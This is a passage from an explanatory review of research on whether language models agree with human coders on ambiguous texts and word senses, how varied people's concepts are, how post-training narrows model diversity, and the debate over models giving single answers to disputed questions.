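To find out whether models have trouble with the same texts as people, Nakamura and colleagues set aside one of the three coders and counted a text as clear if the other two gave it the same label and ambiguous if they didn't. They then checked how often each model agreed with the coder they had set aside, doing this for each coder in turn. In the more reliable studies, the models' average agreement fell from about 89 percent on clear texts to 66 percent on ambiguous ones. In the less reliable studies, it fell from about 81 to 65 percent.

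The paper's counts of unanimous and split texts imply that the third coder agreed with the other two about 93 percent of the time in the more reliable studies and 84 percent in the others. On the clear texts, the models, including the weakest one, therefore averaged 3 or 4 percentage points below a human coder.

On the ambiguous texts, one of the other two coders has said "yes" and the other "no", so the third must agree with exactly one of them. Agreement between people is therefore fixed at 50 percent, and comparing it with the models' 66 percent cannot show whether models agree with people better than people agree with each other. The third coder's label is always the majority label, so 66 percent is how often a model's label matches the one that two of the three coders chose.

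Whether 66 percent agreement with the majority is high depends on how often a fourth coder would side with that majority. If a proportion *p* of all similar coders would say "yes" to a text, and three of them split two to one, a fourth would side with the majority with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This equals 0.66 when *p* is about 0.78. The models therefore did as well as a fourth coder would if about 78 percent of coders would give the same answer on a typical split text. That is plausible, but confirming it would require more coders.

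A smaller test avoids this problem by selecting texts according to how much the models agreed on them. From each of two studies, one on climate security and one on fiscal policy, the researchers took the 10 texts on which the models agreed most and the 10 on which they agreed least. They also recruited two specialists with doctorates for the climate security study and three for the fiscal policy study. The table shows how often pairs of judges gave the same label.

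| Pair of judges | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| two of the three coders | 93% | 60% |
| two specialists | 93% | 60% |
| a model and a coder | 96% | 58% |
| two models | 99% | 57% |

The two rows with models provide little evidence, because the researchers selected the texts by how much the models agreed. If the models split evenly on a text, half of them will agree with any coder. But this selection did not force the coders or the specialists to disagree on these texts, and their agreement still fell by a third. The coders' figures imply that all three gave the same label to 18 of the 20 texts on which the models agreed, but to only 8 of the other 20. If the three had labeled by coin toss, they would have all agreed on about 5 of 20.

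The models were free to vary in the first test and the people in the second, and agreement fell sharply in both. This is good evidence that models and people find the same texts difficult. However, the second test covers only 40 texts, and the specialists' identical percentages are partly a coincidence.

### Whether the models are as divided as people

The researchers conclude that people and recent models are "observationally equivalent" as coders, but the two groups could find the same texts difficult without being equally divided over them. The researchers measured disagreement among the 13 models as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion of models that answer "yes" for a text. This measure is 0 when all the models agree, 0.14 when one of the 13 differs from the rest, 0.26 when two do, and almost 0.5 when they split seven to six. In the more reliable studies, it averaged 0.075 on texts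 where the three human coders were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they split. The averages in the less reliable studies were similar, at 0.085 and 0.239.

The models therefore disagree with one another about three times as much where people disagree as where they agree. However, 0.250 is roughly what two dissenters out of 13 would produce, whereas the coders on these texts were split two to one. This comparison is unfair to the models because the texts were chosen for the coders' disagreement. The paper's averages over all the texts allow a fairer one. They imply that in the more reliable studies, two different models disagreed on about 12 percent of texts and two coders on 13 percent, and in the less reliable studies, on about 15 percent and 25 percent.

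On the texts where people disagreed most, 13 models from six companies agreed with one another considerably more than three students at the same university did. Some of the students' extra disagreement may be due to carelessness, which models are less prone to. But a near-unanimous vote of models does not always mean that a text is clear.

Repeating the question to a single model is an even less dependable way to detect disagreement among coders, because some models hardly ever change their answers. The researchers ran seven of the open models ten times on each text at a temperature of 1, the same setting as in the tests of GPT-3.5 on vehicles. GPT-OSS 20B changed its answer at least once on 41 percent of the texts that split the coders and on 11 percent of the others. Gemma 3 27B did so on 2 percent and 1 percent, respectively.

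The three coders were also the paper's authors and knew what they hoped to find. To check their results with people who did not know this, they recruited 165 American adults online and gave each of them 20 texts from one study. The models had agreed most on half of these texts and least on the other half. The recruits' disagreement, measured on the same scale as the models', was 0.24 on the texts where the models had agreed most and 0.38 on those where they had agreed least. Disagreement rose in this way across the 14 studies as a whole but not in the two with specialists, where pairs of recruits agreed on only 60 percent of even the texts on which the models had agreed most.

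The recruits agreed with the three coders less than the models did, with an average alpha of 0.20 against 0.33. The researchers attributed this to lower attention, although they had excluded everyone who failed an attention check. Ordinary readers may also understand terms like "moral rhetoric" differently from political scientists. The models' agreement with the three coders may therefore show how well the models follow a codebook as a trained reader would, rather than whether they share the public's concepts.

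### Clearer rules and unresolved cases

If gaps in the rules cause disagreement, filling them should reduce it. The researchers tested this on one task, deciding whether Cold War advice to US presidents was about an adversary's domestic politics. They wrote a more explicit codebook with guidance for mixed cases and had the texts labelled again. Agreement between the coders rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Mistral 7B and another small model did worse with the longer instructions.

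The coders had written the new rules themselves and had already seen the texts, so their agreement was likely to improve somewhat. But the online recruits, who had done neither, also disagreed with each other less under the new codebook. This suggests that much of the original disagreement was about where the category ended, which a rule can settle. Higher agreement is not evidence that the new boundary is the right one.

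For texts that remain disputed, Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range. If 30 of 100 speeches clearly treat climate change as a security threat, 60 clearly don't, and 10 are ambiguous, the proportion lies between 30 and 40 percent, depending on how the ambiguous speeches are counted. Researchers can use disagreement between models to find likely ambiguous texts in a large collection. Models sometimes agree on texts that divide people, which would make the range too narrow, so the method corrects it by having people judge a random sample.

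### Fine and coarse word senses

Judging which sense of a word a sentence uses is a similar task, but with more than two possible answers. Some of the senses listed in dictionaries and databases like WordNet differ only slightly. One sentence in a standard test mentions "fundamental insights" into cancer. WordNet lists one sense of "fundamental" about basic principles and another about far-reaching effects, and one expert wrote that "both senses fit perfectly".

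Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, had three professional lexicographers review 363 doubtful items from a test of 4,917. The lexicographers independently chose the best WordNet sense for each item, and all three agreed on only 35.5 percent of the items. The researchers kept the 307 items on which at least two agreed and compared the lexicographers with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5. They then merged closely related senses into coarser ones and scored the same answers again. The table gives the average kappa for each kind of pair.

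| Pair of judges | Fine senses | Coarse senses |
|---|---|---|
| two lexicographers | 0.600 | 0.805 |
| a lexicographer and a model | 0.551 | 0.812 |
| two models | 0.788 | 0.932 |

With fine senses, models agreed with the lexicographers less than the lexicographers agreed with each other. The gap was 0.049 (95 percent confidence interval 0.007 to 0.092), so it is probably real but could be very small. With coarse senses, the gap disappeared. Unlike in the vehicle studies, the researchers decided beforehand how large a difference they would treat as negligible, and the difference for coarse senses was within that margin.

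Most of the researchers work at Glite, a company building a dictionary for language learners, and the coarse senses in the table are Glite's own. The researchers repeated the analysis with three public sets of coarse senses. Models scored slightly below the lexicographers on all three, but never significantly so. The difference was within the margin on two sets, and the result on the third was inconclusive.

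Even random merging of senses raises agreement, because it leaves fewer ways to disagree. Across 1,000 random mergers that produced groups of the same sizes as Glite's, agreement among the lexicographers rose by 0.09 on average. Glite's merger raised it by 0.20, so about half of the improvement comes from merging the particular senses that experts confuse.

Leaving out the 29 items on which the lexicographers chose three different senses favours them, because they never agreed with each other on these items, while a model could have agreed with one of them each time. Including these items could not have reduced the gap for fine senses below about 0.02. On the other hand, the lexicographers' screens highlighted the senses that earlier annotators or automatic systems had marked as plausible. The researchers warned them not to treat this as a hint, but it may still have made their answers more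 like the models'.

Models agreed with each other much more than experts did with each other, as in the less reliable political science studies. Philippov and colleagues attribute this to shared biases from similar training data. In the phrase "negotiation text", for example, all three lexicographers took "negotiation" to mean the activity of negotiating, while all three models took it to mean a particular discussion. In a sentence about the "best" thing to do, the lexicographers split two to one between "most advisable" and "having the most positive qualities", and the models split between the same two senses. The researchers present this split as a sign that models are uncertain where people are, but the kappas suggest that models agree on many items that divide experts.

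### Probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events

A model's final answers may not show information it has about how close a case was. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for such information in the vectors inside models, using sentences that describe four kinds of event. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable, because "yesterday" is not something one can use.

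The comparison of forty models measured typicality by how close an item's vector lies to the vector of the category's name. Lepori and colleagues instead found the direction that separates two categories. They took pairs of sentences that differ only in the kind of event, subtracted one sentence's vector from the other's, and averaged the differences. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and the vectors for two probable events were (6, 2) and (5, 4), while those for the matching impossible events were (2, 3) and (3, 1). The differences are (4, −1) and (2, 3), which average to (3, 1). To score a new sentence, one multiplies its first number by 3 and its second by 1, then adds the results. A sentence at (4, 2) scores 14 and one at (1, 3) scores 6, so the first describes the more probable event. A sentence that scores about 10 lies between them.

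The researchers built these directions from one set of sentences and tested them on three others, some of which described different kinds of impossibility. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions separated the categories at least as well as sentence probability did, and often much better. Smaller models did worse. The distinction between inconceivable events and the rest appeared first, both during training and across the layers, and the distinction between improbable and impossible events appeared last. Young children also have trouble telling improbable events from impossible ones.

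The researchers then compared the sentences' positions with how people had sorted them. Sentences of the same kind formed clusters, and people disagreed more about sentences that lay between clusters. The directions came from pairs of sentences that experts had assigned to definite categories, which gave no information about how many people would disagree. The models' vectors therefore contained some information about which cases are borderline, and the researchers could recover it using only examples with settled labels.

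This method is closer to the threshold model than counting several models' votes, because it places every sentence on a scale and people disagree about the ones in the middle. But the sentences were written to fit four categories, and the largest model had only 13 billion parameters. Like the comparison of forty models, the method also leaves out closed models.

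## One concept in the model, several among people

The Leuven students fell into groups with different concepts of sport. No model can match them all, so anyone asking whether a model has the human concept must first decide whose concept it should match.

One answer is that there is only one concept, which people understand to different degrees. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the outside world helps determine what a word applies to, and Tyler Burge distinguished a concept from a person's "conception" of it, which can be incomplete or mistaken. On this view, a model's concept of a fish should match the biological facts, but few comparable facts determine what counts as furniture or a sport.

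Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, set the philosophical question aside and measured people's conceptions. They had 125 people write short definitions of concepts, and used each person's definitions to predict that person's judgments about examples. The predictions were right 63 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and the participants' own consistency set a ceiling of 89 percent. A person's definitions therefore help predict how they apply a word, but they give only about a third of the possible improvement over guessing.

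### Counting the concepts behind a word

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to estimate how many different concepts people attach to the same word. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and gave each one animal, such as a finch, or one politician, such as Abraham Lincoln. Participants answered questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" for all 36 pairs of the other nine animals or politicians on the list. They answered every question twice, and each time guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

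People repeated their first answer 88 percent of the time. The researchers then used a statistical model that sorts people into clusters with similar answers. The number of clusters isn't fixed in advance. The model keeps it small, but adds a cluster when people's answers differ by more than their 12 percent inconsistency can explain. With about 90 people per word, it found 5 to 13 clusters for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians.

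A larger sample would probably contain more clusters. To estimate how many, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. If a sample contains many species seen only once, it has probably missed others. In its simplest form, the method adds *a*²/(2*b*) to the number of clusters found, where *a* is the number of clusters with one person and *b* the number with two. For example, if a sample had ten clusters, four with one person and two with two people, the estimate for the population would be about 14. The researchers used a refined version, and their estimates ranged from about 5 to 50.

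The chance that two random people share a concept depends on the sizes of the clusters as well as their number. It is high if nearly everyone holds the same concept, even if there are many rare ones. If 60 percent of people hold one concept, 30 percent a second and 10 percent a third, the chance is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46 percent. Marti and colleagues estimate it at about 14 to 70 percent for the animals and 13 to 33 percent for the politicians.

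They also report that agreement between people averages 50 percent, ranging from 33 to 62 percent, and conclude that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree on a typical question. This is probably too pessimistic. When a question has two possible answers, average agreement can't fall noticeably below 50 percent, even if people split evenly. The 33 percent figure must therefore measure something other than the share of matching answers. If it corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does, an average of 50 percent could correspond to about 75 percent matching answers. The estimates from the clusters don't have this problem.

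A second experiment supports the clusters. The researchers asked 1,000 other people whether each of 105 adjectives applied to two of the animals or politicians, and found 6 to 11 clusters for the animals and 6 to 16 for the politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Some of them may have disagreed about what "graceful" means rather than about seals.

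Both experiments measured consistency within one session, when people could still remember their first answers. If opinions drift over weeks, as some did in the 1978 study, some of the clusters may reflect passing opinions. The clusters also show differences in judgments of similarity, not membership. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a seal or a salmon and still agree on which animals are birds.

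People hardly noticed the variation. They tended to guess that about two thirds of others would agree with them, even when almost nobody did. Someone who asks a chatbot about a disputed case is therefore likely to assume that the chatbot uses the word as they do.

### Diversity before and after preference training

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, gave the animal and politician questions to language models to test whether a model can stand in for a varied population. They also tested whether preference training, which moves a model towards answers that people or another AI system prefer, reduces the model's variety. They compared five pairs of open models with 7 billion parameters, where one model in each pair had preference training and the other did not. To simulate different people, they raised the temperature or put a short text before the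 question. The text was a description of an invented person, an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, or such a sentence with its words scrambled.

The study also tested colour associations. People had earlier been asked twice to choose the colour they associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". A person's two choices were usually closer together than the choices of two different people, so each person's associations were stable but differed from other people's. The score for this gap averaged 15.82 for people and was smaller for every model.

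Models with preference training were generally less diverse than their counterparts without it. The training lowered the colour score by about half a point on average, which is small compared with 15.82. For animals and politicians, the estimated probability that a simulated population held several concepts was about 8 percentage points lower with the training. One pair of models, built on Google's Gemma, was an exception in some conditions. People's concepts varied more for politicians than for animals, but the models mostly did not show this difference.

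Simulated people disagreed with one another at least as much as real people did, but their disagreements rarely formed clusters and were mostly noise. Unrelated or scrambled text increased diversity more than descriptions of invented people did, which suggests that a description like "a 52-year-old nurse from Ohio" gives a model little information about how that person thinks about finches.

The human baseline for the animals and politicians is doubtful. Murthy and colleagues put the probability that people hold more than one concept at 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians, but Marti and colleagues found that people almost certainly hold more than one concept for every word. The lower figures look more like the chance that two random people hold different concepts. This doubt affects the comparison of models with people but not the comparison between models, since the researchers treated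 all the models alike.

### Newer models

The models in that study are now old and very small. Newer work finds similar narrowing with other measures, though none of it repeats the count of concepts. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected 25.9 million answers from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured how well models predicted each person's answers. Base models predicted them better than the assistants that companies trained from them. The gap was small but grew between generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Telling a model a participant's age, education and nationality made almost no difference.

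Further training makes models answer more predictably, but that can't be the only reason for the loss. Binz and colleagues found that the training also made a model's most likely answer match people's less often, which wouldn't happen if it only made that answer more likely.

Stages of training other than preference training can also cause the narrowing. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) compares models' answers with people's on an international survey of values. In one family of models, training on example answers reduced the spread of answers by about half while accuracy rose by only 0.9 percentage points, and preference training then restored a little of the spread. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the stage at which diversity falls varies between models, and that a model's answers can become more alike in meaning even when their wording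 stays varied.

This suggests that Murthy and colleagues underestimated the total loss. In four of their pairs, the model without preference training had already received other training after learning to predict text. The fifth pair included a base model, but they left its results out because it gave too many invalid answers.

Preference training can turn a modest majority into near unanimity. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the result of such training. The model's original probability for each answer is multiplied by e^(β*r*) and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's reward, and β is larger when training allows the model to move further from where it started. Suppose a model first calls a tomato a vegetable half the time, and that the reward for each answer equals the share of raters who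 prefer it, 0.6 for "vegetable" and 0.4 for "fruit". The probability of "vegetable" after training is

1/(1 + e^(−0.2β)).

This is 73 percent when β is 5, 88 percent when it is 10 and 98 percent when it is 20, while the raters remain split six to four.

Answers that vary less can still be closer to the average person's. Instruction-tuned models were closer than base models to the map of pooled human judgments that Studdiford and colleagues used. Pooling removes the differences between people, so comparing a model with this map can't show whether the model has lost them too. The review *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that group averages can make the match between models and people seem more general than it is.

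### Twenty-five concepts

In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, a follow-up to the study of definitions with the same main title, Durstewitz (2026) directly compared one model with a population. He chose 25 sensitive concepts, including gender, addiction and suicide, for which an existing dataset records the first three words that came to people's minds. He asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for three words 20 times per concept, at a temperature of 0.7. To measure the distance between any two answers, he used a program that put each set of three words into a standard sentence and turned the sentence into a vector.

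For 22 of the 25 concepts, the model's answers were closer on average to a person's answers than people's answers were to one another. There was no clear difference for gender and addiction, and for suicide the model's answers were further away. Durstewitz also found that the standard deviation of the distances between two people's answers averaged 0.042, about 3.4 times the 0.012 for two answers from the model.

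The figure of 3.4 is an indirect measure of diversity. If the members of a group were all equally far apart, the standard deviation of their distances would be zero, however much they disagreed. The average distance between two answers would measure their spread more directly. A temperature of 0.7 also makes a model's answers more alike than the setting of 1 that Engel and McAdams used. Durstewitz suggests that preference training may have made the model's answers less varied, but he tested only one model and had no earlier version to compare it with. He presents the study as a demonstration of the method.

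### Why the average agrees best

Suppose that six of ten people call the tomato a vegetable and four don't. Of the 45 possible pairs of people, 15 agree that it is a vegetable and 6 agree that it is not, so two people agree 47 percent of the time. A model that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a person 60 percent of the time, and it would also do better than the pairs in any other split with a majority. The table also includes a model that says "vegetable" at random six times out of ten.

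| Who answers | Average agreement with the ten people | "Vegetable" answers if asked many times |
|---|---|---|
| another of the ten people | 47% | 60% across the group |
| model that always says "vegetable" | 60% | 100% |
| model that says "vegetable" 60% of the time | 52% | 60% |

Suppose six of ten people call an item a vegetable and four do not. A researcher who scored models by their agreement with individuals would prefer a model that always says "vegetable" to one that reproduces the split, although the first model never agrees with the other four people. The second model scores lower because it varies its answers at random, so they often differ from the answer of the person it is compared with.

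On the tomato alone, the four dissenters never agree with the first model. With more items, the model can agree with each person more often than other people do. Suppose the same ten people judge ten disputed items, each item splits them six to four, and each person is in the minority on four items. A model that always gives the majority answer agrees with each person on six of the ten items, while each person agrees with the other nine on only 47 percent of answers on average. The model is therefore closer to each person than the other nine are on average, though nobody gives all ten of its answers.

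The same thing happens with the vectors in Durstewitz's study. If the cosine between two people's vectors averages 0.49, a vector pointing in the people's average direction has an average cosine of √0.49, or 0.7, with them. The square root of a number between 0 and 1 is larger than the number, so an exactly average answer would be closer to people than they are to one another for all 25 concepts. A typical but rather uniform respondent would produce the result for 22 concepts, so it doesn't show that the model understands these concepts better than people do.

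### When one answer is enough

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that a model can do harm by giving a single answer to a disputed question. They define ambiguity collapse as a model choosing one reading of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle its meaning. The definition covers both words with several meanings and words with fuzzy boundaries.

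One of their examples comes from Iowa, where a school district in 2023 had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to identify them. Some passages in the Bible make it a borderline case. If ChatGPT answers only yes or no, the librarians don't learn that it was borderline or why. In other cases, the user doesn't see other possible readings of a word. For example, a manager who asks which applicant is most "qualified" may receive a name without learning that the model favoured experience over teamwork.

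People also settle ambiguous words all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models differ because many people put their questions to the same system, tend to treat its answer as final, and can't appeal it as they could a court's ruling. The objection would therefore remain even if models predicted the majority's answer perfectly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also argue that asking a chatbot what "landscaping" means in the trampoline case assumes one correct answer, when choosing among the readings is the judge's job.

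The argument is mainly conceptual. It shows how harm could arise, but not how often users are misled or whether they would have considered other readings without a model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also accept that a model must often choose one reading to be useful.

There is a good case for giving a single answer in many situations. A customs officer has to decide whether to charge duty on tomatoes, and importers need to know the decision. Someone who asks for a list of vegetables to plant doesn't want a note that tomatoes are botanically fruit. Supporters of using models in court add that a consistent majority reading leaves judges less room to choose whichever dictionary suits them. A model that reproduced the six-to-four split by answering at random would be worse in all these cases, because it would treat identical questions differently.

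Whether a single answer is harmless depends partly on whether the user can change it. Dierking and colleagues consider a narrow default a useful fallback if the model adapts when it learns more. An assistant may suggest a recipe with meat but should change it if it learns that the user is vegan. Similarly, a model can call tomatoes vegetables by default if it can also apply the botanist's concept on request.

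Their experiments show that training can damage this ability. They trained models to favour one side on questions about everyday decisions where, for example, an individualist and a collectivist would choose differently. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer belonged to it. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the ability and left the default mostly unchanged. The training was deliberately one-sided, so the size of the loss doesn't carry over to commercial models. Researchers should still test a model's default answer about the tomato separately from its ability to answer as a botanist or a cook.

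Dierking and colleagues also propose training a model to express different views in chosen proportions. This would prevent a small majority's view from dominating the model's answers, but the developer would have to choose the proportions, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to developers having this kind of power. For a single question, describing the disagreement may be more useful. "Most people call it a vegetable, but botanists class it as a fruit" gives every user more information than a fixed or random answer would.

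To do this only where it is needed, a system has to recognise disputed cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a way to moderate online content in which a model judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy, and people review the posts that get inconsistent verdicts. This would catch some borderline posts but miss those on which people disagree and the model always gives the same answer, as GPT-3.5 did about bicycles.
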